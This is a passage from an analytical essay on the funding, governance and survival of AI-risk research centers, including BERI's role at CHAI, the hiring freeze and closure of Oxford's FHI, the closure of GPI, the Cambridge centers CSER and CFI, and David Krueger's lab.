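The Cambridge group CSER has survived, though the fund's records list only $57,000 for its work with BERI, in 2020 and 2021. Other donors may have paid for more, but the amount of money going through BERI does not predict which groups last.

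BERI could pay an assistant or a contractor for FHI, but it could not give anyone an Oxford research post or make the university approve one. At CHAI, Berkeley already employed the professors and enrolled the students, so BERI only had to provide the help the university didn't. An outside nonprofit can make a group faster and more pleasant to work in, but it can't replace a host department willing to keep the group's researchers.

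### Accountability and overlapping roles

University procedures are slow partly because they protect people, by requiring professors to advertise jobs, justify purchases and follow rules on pay and complaints. When BERI employs someone who works for a Berkeley professor, that person's daily boss is outside the organization that legally employs them. If the professor and BERI disagree about hours or conduct, it may be unclear who has to settle the matter.

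The arrangement also makes CHAI depend on BERI's finances. If BERI ran out of money, Russell would lose his assistant and CHAI's interns might lose their pay, even if CHAI had plenty of money in its Berkeley accounts. BERI does little to reduce CHAI's dependence on its main donor, Open Philanthropy, which supplied about two-thirds of the known money that went through BERI for CHAI.

Another concern is how few people are behind the organizations involved. Critch founded BERI, works part-time at CHAI and, according to CHAI, supports the work of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund acknowledges that BERI gave about $2 million to start it in 2019, using donations from Tallinn. On the fund's recommendations, Tallinn later gave $898,000 for Critch's work at CHAI and several hundred thousand dollars to BERI.

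None of this shows that anyone behaved improperly. The fund recommends grants, but the donors decide, and Tallinn had been giving money to BERI since before the fund existed. He almost certainly knew about the connections. No public evidence shows that Critch judged his own application, and Bernath was already running BERI at the time of the 2021 gift.

The overlap makes the grants weaker evidence of outside confidence in CHAI. A gift made on the fund's recommendation shows that people who already knew and trusted the center still did, whereas an NSF award would reflect the judgment of outsiders. An applicant without those connections might also reasonably wonder whether it had the same chance.

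According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, Critch wrote as early as 2017 that he wanted to know for himself that "we're operating in a way that is deserving of the implicit trust" of society and its institutions. That aim sounds sincere, but it doesn't replace rules about who must step aside from a decision.

Publishing records is a better safeguard, and BERI does this fairly well compared with the center it serves. It has a public page on its activities and releases annual reports, and Open Philanthropy posted BERI's 2017 proposal and budget for the CHAI collaboration. CHAI's progress reports for 2022 and 2023 describe its donors only in general terms. A one-page statement of the center's income, spending and savings would resolve most of the uncertainty about how it has covered its expenses since January 2026.

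## Two Oxford institutes that closed

Like CHAI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a host department. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had to approve its appointments and process its grants. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) belonged to the same faculty.

FHI lacked a host that worked on the same subjects. It was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but in its later years most of its researchers were not philosophers, as its founder and director, Nick Bostrom, complained in a statement that the Oxford Times reprinted. In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and the institute closed in April 2024. GPI, which did more conventional academic work, lasted until July 2025.

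### From three researchers to about forty staff

Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin's gift of over £70 million was then the largest in Oxford's history. FHI's small share was enough to pay a few people for three years, according to the journalist Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One was Anders Sandberg, who had a PhD in computational neuroscience and stayed until it closed. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so it needed candidates whose work they could understand. Its first major project, funded by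 the EU, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

From 2005 to 2016 about 60% of FHI's funding came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Sandberg's figures add up to a little over £4 million. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models could make them all fail at once. Sandberg thought this research was useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

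FHI's finances improved after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2015 its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, and the European Research Council later awarded €2 million. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017, apparently the same grant of about $2 million it had counted in its 2016 total. In 2018 it gave £13.3 million, about three times what Martin's school, Amlin and private donors had provided in FHI's first eleven years. The donation behind that grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time.

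The institute grew quickly. It started teams on AI governance and biological risks, and in 2018 it launched the Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years to get started in the field. It also began to fund Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. FHI therefore had PhD students, but other departments admitted them and awarded their degrees. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

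FHI did not close for lack of money. Its 2018 grant was worth some $17 million (at about $1.30 to the pound), nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's three grants to Berkeley for CHAI combined. A large part of the FHI grant remained unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then imposed its freeze.

### How a hiring freeze empties an institute

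FHI relied on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends the practice, saying that Oxford found it practically impossible to fire anyone, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual people and part with those who didn't work out. By his rough estimate, FHI offered an extension to 30% of people when their first contract ended.

An institute run this way has to hire constantly. If 40 people have three-year contracts that end at evenly spaced times, about 13 contracts run out each year. FHI, extending 30% of them, would keep four people and need nine new ones to stay the same size. The table shows what would happen if the institute stopped hiring but kept extending contracts at that rate, each for the same length as before.

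| Years since the freeze | Staff, if contracts last three years | Staff, if contracts last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 31 | 26 |
| 2 | 21 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |

Within three years at least two-thirds of the staff are gone, without anyone having decided to close the institute.

The actual decline was less regular than the table shows. FHI probably wanted to extend more contracts than usual once it couldn't replace people, and the faculty occasionally agreed to an exception. But some people resign early when their colleagues are leaving. The freeze began in late 2020, and Ough reports that by June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

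Part of that fall came from the departure of FHI's AI governance program, which Allan Dafoe had set up in 2017 and which had become the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The move was good for the research, and Sandberg counts the new organization as a great success, but FHI could not recruit another team to replace it.

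In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement. This seems to have been the first explicit decision to end FHI, about three years after the freeze began to have the same effect. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on April 16.

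Sandberg later wrote in a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), that short contracts were bad for people's careers and "really bit us once we could not hire". But he thought they also put off careerists and attracted people who cared about the work. Both points are probably right, and short contracts suit an institute for as long as its host cooperates.

### The 308 emails

One of FHI's administrators invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many to get one small grant into FHI's account at the faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, one Oxford is more than 15 hours of work.

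Other obstacles affected the research more directly. FHI wanted to mix disciplines, but according to Sandberg, arranging a senior appointment for someone whose discipline belonged to another faculty was nearly impossible. The institute also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, which in some cases kept out candidates from underrepresented groups. By 2022 its staff could not update FHI's website.

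A more serious example came during the pandemic, when Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money was for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. FHI had BERI's help, but evidently this did not solve every problem of this kind.

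The faculty had complaints of its own. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These were minor problems, but they made extra work for administrators who had nothing to gain from FHI's research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI's administration before he left to help start CSER at Cambridge, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

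### Who was responsible

Almost everything known about the dispute comes from FHI's side. In a three-sentence public statement, the university said that it regularly considers how best to organize its research, that it had decided to close FHI, and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue this important work. When Ough sent a detailed list of questions, he got the same statement back. Several former staff said that relations worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, but the chair declined to comment.

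The best evidence for the faculty's case therefore comes from FHI's own people. Sandberg wrote that the institute "did not invest enough in university politics" to build a stable relationship with its faculty. He also acknowledged that it made serious mistakes in its messages to other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would come across, and that it kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. Sandberg loved FHI and had no obvious reason to invent these failings, so his admissions deserve more weight than his complaints about the bureaucracy, which every former employee had a motive to share.

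*Thoughts at the End of an Era* compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of nooks where colorful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". The fish could stay there and be vulnerable, or enlarge the hole and upset the neighbors.

Bostrom puts more of the blame on the faculty. He described the end as "death by bureaucracy" and spoke of a growing pressure to conform. He told Ough that a philosophy faculty thinks about hiring in terms of teaching, so when its specialist in ancient philosophy retires after 40 years, it looks for another one. This is something of a caricature, but FHI's position did have a real weakness, because its researchers did not have to teach and losing them would not have left a gap in the faculty's timetable.

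Some of Bostrom's colleagues thought he was part of the problem. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom believes it set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this went down badly, which isn't surprising, because universities like to receive donors' money but not their advice on governance.

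Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, that a good part of FHI's work was poor and might even have harmed the understanding of global risks. She thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political environment. Biopolitical Times' *End of the Future of Humanity* calls FHI's interests, including effective altruism and human enhancement, "pernicious ideologies". In an online discussion, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathized with Oxford because some of FHI's later policy papers looked more like activism than science. Another replied that social scientists often publish policy recommendations, many of them far more controversial.

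These criticisms may be fair, but there is little evidence that they caused the closure. An academic from a different department had the second-hand impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI. The faculty evidently did not object to the subject, since four months after the closure Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI.

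Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, offered a more convincing explanation. He said the faculty's "currency" was highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. As FHI won grants with fewer conditions, it had less need to produce the kind of work the faculty respected. By contrast, a CHAI student's ICML paper satisfies both the center's donors and the department.

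This mismatch explains why the faculty had little reason to put up with FHI, but not why the two sides failed to negotiate a separation. FHI's senior staff considered several:

- Bostrom could keep control of the research and hand the management to a chief executive.
- The institute could join one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing.
- It could move to the physics faculty, and staff held discussions about this.
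- It could leave the university altogether, as its governance team did.

None of these happened. Staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford. Some suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged the move to physics but have published no proof. Bostrom now wishes he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

In 2019, FHI's staff listed possible threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. Many people suggested some version of trouble with the administration, including a hiring freeze. According to Ough, somebody also raised the risk that too much of FHI's research would stay in private documents and never have any effect, which seems to have happened to the list as well.

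### Scandals that came after the freeze

Two scandals damaged FHI's reputation shortly before it closed, though they may not have caused the closure. In late 2022 the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that grew up partly around FHI, and people from the institute had been traveling to the Bahamas while he planned his giving there. In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In the email he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He attached an apology that some of his own staff found insensitive.

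The freeze had started in 2020, so neither scandal can have caused it. A commenter on *FHI has shut down yesterday*, whom Oxford had consulted when it reviewed the institute's position, wrote that relations with the faculty were "already highly dysfunctional" before the email came out.

The restrictions were probably specific to FHI. Their date fits the pandemic, since many universities cut hiring in 2020, but an emergency measure would not normally have stopped FHI from raising money too, or have lasted more than three years. GPI also received new grants in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Much of that money went through an outside charity, so it doesn't prove that the faculty treated GPI more generously, but GPI also seems to have been able to recruit.

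The scandals may still have hastened the end, because Bostrom's suspension would have made any rescue plan hard to pursue. Oxford suspended him while it investigated the email, and for about seven months he could not contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. His staff asked the university what would happen to FHI, but Ough heard that it refused to discuss the question with them because it was a matter for Bostrom, as director.

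In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. The faculty made its decision on the contracts later that year. According to Bostrom, the university said that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

The 308 emails may make that reason believable, but the faculty was partly responsible for the shortage. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts at FHI and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours.

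### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI's closure casts doubt on the explanation that FHI failed because it was strange and uncooperative. GPI opened in 2018 to study how people who want to do the most good should set their priorities. Its founding director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, and most of its work was in philosophy and economics, with psychology added later. Ough described it as "less zany than FHI and more academically legible".

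The Global Priorities Institute's publications support that description. Its *History of GPI* lists articles in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *American Economic Review*, which are among the most respected journals in their fields. Some of its research overlapped with that of the AI safety labs. Elliott Thornley, a GPI philosopher, wrote several papers on how to design AI systems that will let people shut them down, which is the question behind CHAI's off-switch game. But he published the main one in *Philosophical Studies*, where a philosophy faculty would notice it.

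The institute also ran 20 workshops, a summer fellowship for early-career researchers, and a program for economists who had not yet started a PhD. Fourteen alumni of that program went on to places at universities such as MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics.

GPI paid its researchers in much the same way as FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* announced a first grant of £2,410,953 over five years. GPI planned to use it for three early-career research fellows without tenure, two operations staff, a bigger office, visitors and seminars, so anyone hired on the grant depended on temporary funding from the start.

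| Open Philanthropy's support for GPI | Amount |
|---|---|
| First grant, over five years | £2,410,953 |
| 2021 and August 2022 | Not included here |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 |
| Two later grants | £2,395,000 |

The amounts in the table add up to £6.87 million, but the true total was higher. Open Philanthropy paid the 2023 grant through the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, and split the later support between that charity and Oxford. GPI also had other funders.

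Greaves's successor was Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt described plans to do more empirical research, move into psychology, and build a network of economists at other universities. She also intended to return to Toronto in the fall to teach. The network made sense for a small institute, since most academics who might work on its questions already had jobs elsewhere. It also made GPI less necessary, because a researcher in Chicago or Texas could continue the work without it.

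Vivalt later resigned for personal reasons, and Adam Bales, a philosopher on GPI's staff, was due to take over as acting director. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI.

### Why GPI might have closed

Neither the Global Priorities Institute nor Oxford has publicly explained why the institute closed. Its staff wrote only that it had closed and that other researchers would continue many threads of its work.

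GPI may have run out of money. The last Open Philanthropy grants in the table total £4.46 million. If GPI spent them evenly between February 2023 and July 2025, it had about £1.8 million a year, a plausible budget for an institute of its size. Philanthropic funding for this kind of research had also become harder to get after FTX failed. But the grants could equally have lasted beyond 2025.

The institute may have had trouble finding a director. It needed somebody senior enough to satisfy Oxford, interested in an unusual field, and willing to spend years on administration. Greaves had already done the job, and Vivalt had come from another continent to do it. A university can usually find an acting director, but finding a permanent one is harder if the funding looks uncertain.

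The faculty could also have lost patience with institutes of this type. That would fit what happened to FHI, but there is no public evidence of a dispute over GPI, and its closing statement, unlike FHI's, contains no complaint. FHI's staff published their strong views about the faculty within days. GPI's staff may have felt the same without saying so publicly.

A more charitable possibility is that GPI's researchers no longer thought a university institute was the best place for them. People who expect AI to change the world within a few years may not want to wait for peer review. As of 2025, Will MacAskill, GPI's best-known philosopher, was at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to extremely capable AI and has no ties to the university. Fin Moorhouse, formerly of FHI, worked there too.

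A combination of these explanations seems more likely than any one alone, since an institute is harder to fund when its director has just left and harder to lead when it has little money.

GPI's work has partly continued without it. Its research agendas are still online, its affiliates have posts at other universities, and it invited readers to sign up for news of any successor. FHI's people also moved elsewhere. Sandberg joined a new research center in Stockholm, and Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior philosophers, worked on AI governance at the Oxford school that James Martin had endowed. Both institutes arguably did more for their fields than many that still exist, but neither survives as an organization with a staff and a budget.

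### What a tenured director protects

GPI's closure suggests that having a tenured professor as director does not make an institute safe. Greaves had a permanent post at Oxford and Vivalt had one in Toronto. Those posts protected them, but did not give GPI's research fellows longer contracts or oblige the faculty to replace anyone who left.

If anything, a permanent job elsewhere makes it easier for a director to leave. Greaves could hand over the institute and remain a philosophy professor, and Vivalt had students to teach in Toronto throughout. A director without such a job has more reason to fight for the institute, as Bostrom did for over three years, though with little success.

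Bostrom's case is a less useful test of tenure because, although he had the title of professor, it is unclear from public accounts whether his post would have continued without FHI. He left Oxford when the institute closed and told Ough that he'd had his "fill of academia".

Russell's tenure does more to sustain CHAI because supervising the center's PhD students is part of his ordinary work as a professor. At GPI, the director's work as a professor was largely separate from the institute's research, so either could end without disrupting the other.

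Greaves could presumably have supervised philosophy doctoral students on GPI's topics, and philosophers do run such small groups. But philosophy PhD students usually work alone and do not depend on their supervisor's grant for a salary or equipment, so a group of them is less like a lab. It also would not have produced GPI's research in economics or psychology.

### One closure or two?

The closures of FHI and GPI may not count as two separate pieces of evidence that interdisciplinary institutes are fragile, because the two had so much in common. They belonged to the same faculty and shared a building, Trajan House, on the edge of Oxford. Open Philanthropy gave large grants to both. Their researchers belonged to the same community and wrote papers together, and the collapse of FTX hurt that community's reputation.

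Two closures are stronger evidence that such institutes are generally fragile if the closures had separate causes. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the institutes are generally fragile, and that a closure is twice as likely if they are. One closure raises that probability to 67%, and a second, unrelated closure raises it to 80%. If a single cause, such as a change in the faculty's policy, was behind both closures, the probability stays at 67% after the second.

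GPI's reason for closing isn't known outside Oxford, so outsiders can't say where it falls between those figures. If the faculty forced it out, the two cases mostly show that Oxford's philosophers were poor hosts for this kind of institute. If it ran out of money or leaders, its closure is stronger evidence of a general problem, because that can happen to any institute on soft money.

Comparing CHAI with FHI and GPI also introduces selection bias. People choose those two partly because they closed, and a list of famous closures will make any kind of organization look fragile. Even FHI, which began with three years of funding, lasted 19 years, almost twice as long as CHAI has existed so far. Sandberg quotes a friend's suggestion that all organizations should perhaps close after 20 years and restart only if they are still useful.

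## Two Cambridge centers that joined a larger institute

Two Cambridge centers are the best evidence that the humanities can be a good home for research on AI risk, though the two Oxford institutes, which both belonged to a philosophy faculty, might suggest otherwise. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, studies threats that could end civilization, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) opened in 2016, the same year as CHAI, and studies the nature, ethics and effects of AI. Both centers hire researchers from many fields, belong to Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, and were still operating in the summer of 2026.

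CFI and CSER now share an institute that offers master's degrees, and teaching has brought CFI some permanent academic posts. CSER's position is weaker because most of its known recent appointments have been temporary.

### Three founders and a £10 million grant

CSER grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen cab between Huw Price, a Cambridge philosophy professor, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who later became one of CHAI's donors. As CSER (2021) recalled on its tenth anniversary, they then met Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and author of *Our Final Century?*, and the three founded the center together. At first it was little more than an announcement. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)*, a 2024 job advertisement, dates CSER's establishment to 2015, probably because it began to operate with staff that year.

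Some of CSER's early money came from funders connected to its founders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, had given CSER over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, paid for a joint Oxford-Cambridge center on AI strategy. Nick Bostrom of FHI led the center with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

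CFI had a much more secure start. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust agreed to give it £10 million over ten years. It was one of four new centers funded through a competition for "bold, disruptive thinking", according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. CSER had developed the proposal with a Cambridge humanities research center. Price became director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, became his deputy. Bostrom led a branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan led one at Imperial College London, and Russell led one at Berkeley.

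The grant averaged £1 million a year, or about $1.5 million at the time, split between four universities. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to create around ten postdoc positions and hoped to "build longer-lasting funding on top of this". Its ten-year term was unusually long. CHAI's first grant lasted five years and FHI's lasted three, so CFI had more time than either to become a permanent part of its university.

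### An institute next to the faculties

In November 2023 Cambridge combined CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA) in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. CHIA builds AI systems. One of its PhD students, for example, was improving software that lets people with severe disabilities type with their eyes. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* gives the official reason for the merger, which is that managing new technology requires history, politics, psychology and ethics as well as technical knowledge.

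The Institute for Technology and Humanity gave a more practical reason, which was that it would offer the three centers a home and a "useful umbrella structure" while each continued its own work. The centers could also share administrators. CSER's staff page from about 2024 listed its coordinator as deputy manager of the whole institute.

The institute's place in the university may matter more than its subject. The University of Cambridge's 2025 recruitment pack, *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*, lists it among the School of Arts and Humanities' institutions, alongside the faculties of English, Classics and Philosophy. Unlike at Oxford, the philosophy faculty sits alongside the institute instead of hosting it. CSER's director is on the institute's management board. The School still has power over the centers, since its staff handle their recruitment, but it already oversees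 institutions as different as a music faculty and a language center.

CHIA's director, Anna Korhonen, is a professor of natural language processing, but her chair is in the modern languages and linguistics faculty, so CHIA does not make the institute a computer science department. CSER did not depend on the AI safety lab that David Krueger led elsewhere at Cambridge, since it listed him only as an affiliate.

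### What a master's degree changes

CFI began teaching before the merger. Its first degree was an MSt, a part-time master's, in AI Ethics and Society, which it runs with the university's Institute of Continuing Education. Its students have included lawyers, journalists, artists, health service staff and senior people from technology companies. By late 2023 CFI had added an MPhil, a full-time master's, in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CSER followed with an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. Cambridge described that degree as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies in its advertisement for two people to lead it, *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2*.

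A degree can bring in money every year without depending on a donor to renew a grant. Suppose a course admits 25 students at £15,000 each, using illustrative figures rather than Cambridge's own. If the university keeps half of the £375,000 in annual fees, the remaining £187,500 would pay three assistant professors at £58,596, the top of the salary range Cambridge advertised for CFI in 2024, before pensions and other employment costs. If enrollment fell by half, the center could afford only one. Fees therefore replace some of the risk of losing a donor with the risk of losing students.

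Teaching also gives Cambridge a reason to keep CFI's staff, a reason Oxford did not have with FHI. If Cambridge closed CFI, it would have to find someone else to teach the students it had already admitted, or stop offering the degrees.

CFI's job advertisements show the effect. In the summer of 2024, University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (CFI) (Fixed Term)* advertised a 12-month post teaching on the MSt. That December the university advertised two permanent posts, one in ethical design and the other in the social science of AI (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI*, 2024). The recruitment pack for the design post gave "student demand for tuition and supervision" as one reason for the vacancy. The person appointed to that post could stay until retirement after a five-year probation.

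| Advertised | Teaching post | Center | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One assistant teaching professor | CFI | 12 months at first |
| 2024 | Two assistant professors | CSER | Fixed term |
| December 2024 | Two assistant professors | CFI | Permanent |
| December 2025 | One assistant professor | CSER | Three years at first |
| June 2026 | One teaching associate | Shared institute | Part-time, fixed term |

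Dorian Peters and Lucius Caviola took the permanent CFI posts in 2025, the Institute for Technology and Humanity announced that autumn. Peters had already been an associate director of CFI, so the appointment let the center keep an existing staff member for longer. CSER's two new assistant professors, Alexandru Marcoci and Charlotte Hammer, also had earlier ties to their center, Marcoci as a researcher and Hammer as an affiliate.

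CSER has not yet made the same move to permanent posts. In its job advertisement *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), the University of Cambridge called its MPhil "popular", but it was trying to attract applicants, and the first students were due to have started only two months earlier. The decision to hire a third assistant professor is better evidence that the course was going well, although the university had money for only three years.

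In return for this security, CFI's new professors have to lecture, mark, supervise and help with admissions, which takes time from research. Master's students leave after a year or two, so they can't do most of a center's research the way CHAI's PhD students do. The institute now offers a PhD as well, which could make the Cambridge centers a little more like labs.

### Replacing the founders

CHAI has never had to replace Russell. Both Cambridge centers have new leaders, though the changes at CSER were far from smooth.

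In July 2023 Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, became CSER's director. The Future of Life Institute had funded the post for five years. CSER had published 24 papers and other works in 2022 and was advising several governments, but according to the grant summary in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), it could not have recruited a director without this funding. The summary also lists a further $1 million for CSER.

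Connelly left after about 18 months to become a vice dean at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* offered his successor a single year, with the option of working part-time. The year was meant to give the center time to argue for a permanent post, which would depend on the success of the new MPhil. One of the new director's tasks was to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". CSER does not seem to have explained what happened to the rest of the five-year funding.

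GPI also lost a director and later closed, but CSER found a replacement. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist with tenure at the University of Helsinki, joined in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Amadae was still director in May 2026, beyond the one year originally offered. It probably helped that CSER had a deputy director to keep it running and a degree about to open. But CSER keeps recruiting directors from permanent jobs abroad, as GPI did with Eva Vivalt.

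CFI's succession was more gradual. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and writer, joined as executive director under Price in 2016 and later took over the center. He also became director of the new institute when it opened. He is now CFI's academic director and leads the institute with Korhonen.

Rachel Adams, the founder of a research group on AI governance, has taken over much of the day-to-day work at CFI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced her appointment as executive director in *Dr Rachel Adams*. Cambridge also advertised that job internally as temporary cover, three days a week for one year from January 2026, in *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*. It is unclear whether Adams holds that temporary post or a longer one. Either way, an experienced insider at CFI has had years to prepare a handover, and CHAI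 has no obvious equivalent among its professors.

### The tenth year of the Leverhulme grant

CFI opened in 2016 with a ten-year grant, which should run out in about 2026. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice* (2025) still described CFI as "Funded by the Leverhulme Trust". Neither the university nor the trust seems to have announced a renewal. The money may last slightly longer than ten years, because CFI did not expect its first researchers to start until April 2017.

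CFI was still open in the summer of 2026, as the end of its Leverhulme funding approached. The Institute for Technology and Humanity listed it as one of its three centers, and the institute's July news included CFI members' work on an EU scientific panel. But a center can look healthy until its last grant is spent, so it was too early to judge how well CFI would manage without Leverhulme.

CFI has at least two other sources of income. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, supports a program on digital technology that CFI runs with the University of Bonn, although a research assistant post on it was initially for only 12 months (University of Cambridge, 2025). Beryl Pong, a researcher at CFI, has a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder. Neither source looks like a replacement for £1 million a year.

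Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists 20 people at CFI in 2026. At least ten have titles such as research fellow or assistant research professor, which usually come with temporary funding. If nothing replaced the grant, those jobs would probably be the most at risk. Peters, Caviola and the master's courses would be safer, so CFI might shrink into something like a small teaching department.

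The original partnership has shrunk. In early 2025 Cambridge named Imperial and Berkeley as CFI's partners but no longer mentioned Oxford, where FHI had closed in 2024.

### Departures and a change of subject

CSER has lost many more researchers than it has kept. Its staff page from Connelly's time listed 18 full-time staff, about ten of them researchers, and 29 former members, many of whom remained affiliates. Like FHI before its freeze, CSER has to keep hiring to stay the same size.

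Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been CSER's executive director and led its AI program, was one of the people who moved. He is now an associate director at CFI. A shared institute makes such moves easy and keeps people at Cambridge. His move left CSER with less expertise in AI, though Marcoci and Shahar Avin still work on it there.

Amadae's main interests include nuclear war, and in 2026 CSER published an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons with the University of Helsinki. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae explains that a generation of arms control experts has died and that others need to pass on what they knew. This work fits CSER's founding purpose, which extended beyond AI, but a donor who supported CSER mainly for its AI work might still be disappointed.

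CFI has moved further from its original plans. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it would have the long-term safe development of AI "at its core", with nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons as part of a broader program. According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, CFI's subjects now include discrimination, design, democracy and the environment, along with consciousness and the nature of intelligence. This breadth probably helps it recruit master's students, many of whom want to use AI ethics in their current jobs. The breadth also makes CFI a less direct counterpart to CHAI, whose researchers are still working on the question they started with.

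Companies can also hire away teaching staff. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who led CFI's educational program, took a job at Google DeepMind in May 2026, according to *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* in the student newspaper Varsity. He planned to continue teaching and research at Cambridge part-time, much as Dragan has kept her Berkeley post. In June the institute advertised for a part-time teaching associate in AI and society (University of Cambridge, *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics*, 2026). It did not link the vacancy to Shevlin's move in the notice.

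## Other AI safety labs led by computer science professors

Cambridge can advertise the job when a lecturer leaves CFI for Google DeepMind, but a university can't hire a new founder for a lab built around one professor. David Krueger left Cambridge in 2024, and his AI safety lab there has been winding down since. Sam Bowman's group at New York University (NYU) continued with two other professors after he began spending most of his time at the AI company Anthropic. Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT and the Stanford Center for AI Safety still have their leaders, so they provide less evidence of what happens when a leader leaves.

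### Krueger's lab at Cambridge

Krueger became an assistant professor at Cambridge in 2021. His group was part of the engineering department's Computational and Biological Learning Lab. Its research included how AI systems exploit flaws in the rewards people give them.

Private donors helped the lab start. ARM Fund's *David Krueger*, an entry in a list of AI safety grants, records a $200,000 grant for computing in February 2021. The group had fewer than two graphics processors per member, none of them state of the art. The entry's main argument for the grant was that a professor running a safety lab could provide a "steady pipeline" of new researchers. Open Philanthropy gave another $250,000 over four years.

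The pipeline at Cambridge ran for about three years. Krueger spent part of 2023 helping set up what is now the UK government's AI Security Institute, and in 2024 he moved to the University of Montreal, where he had done his PhD. He also joined Mila, the Quebec AI institute, and in 2025 won a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. That year he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. Krueger is on leave from Montreal for 2026 and is not accepting new students.

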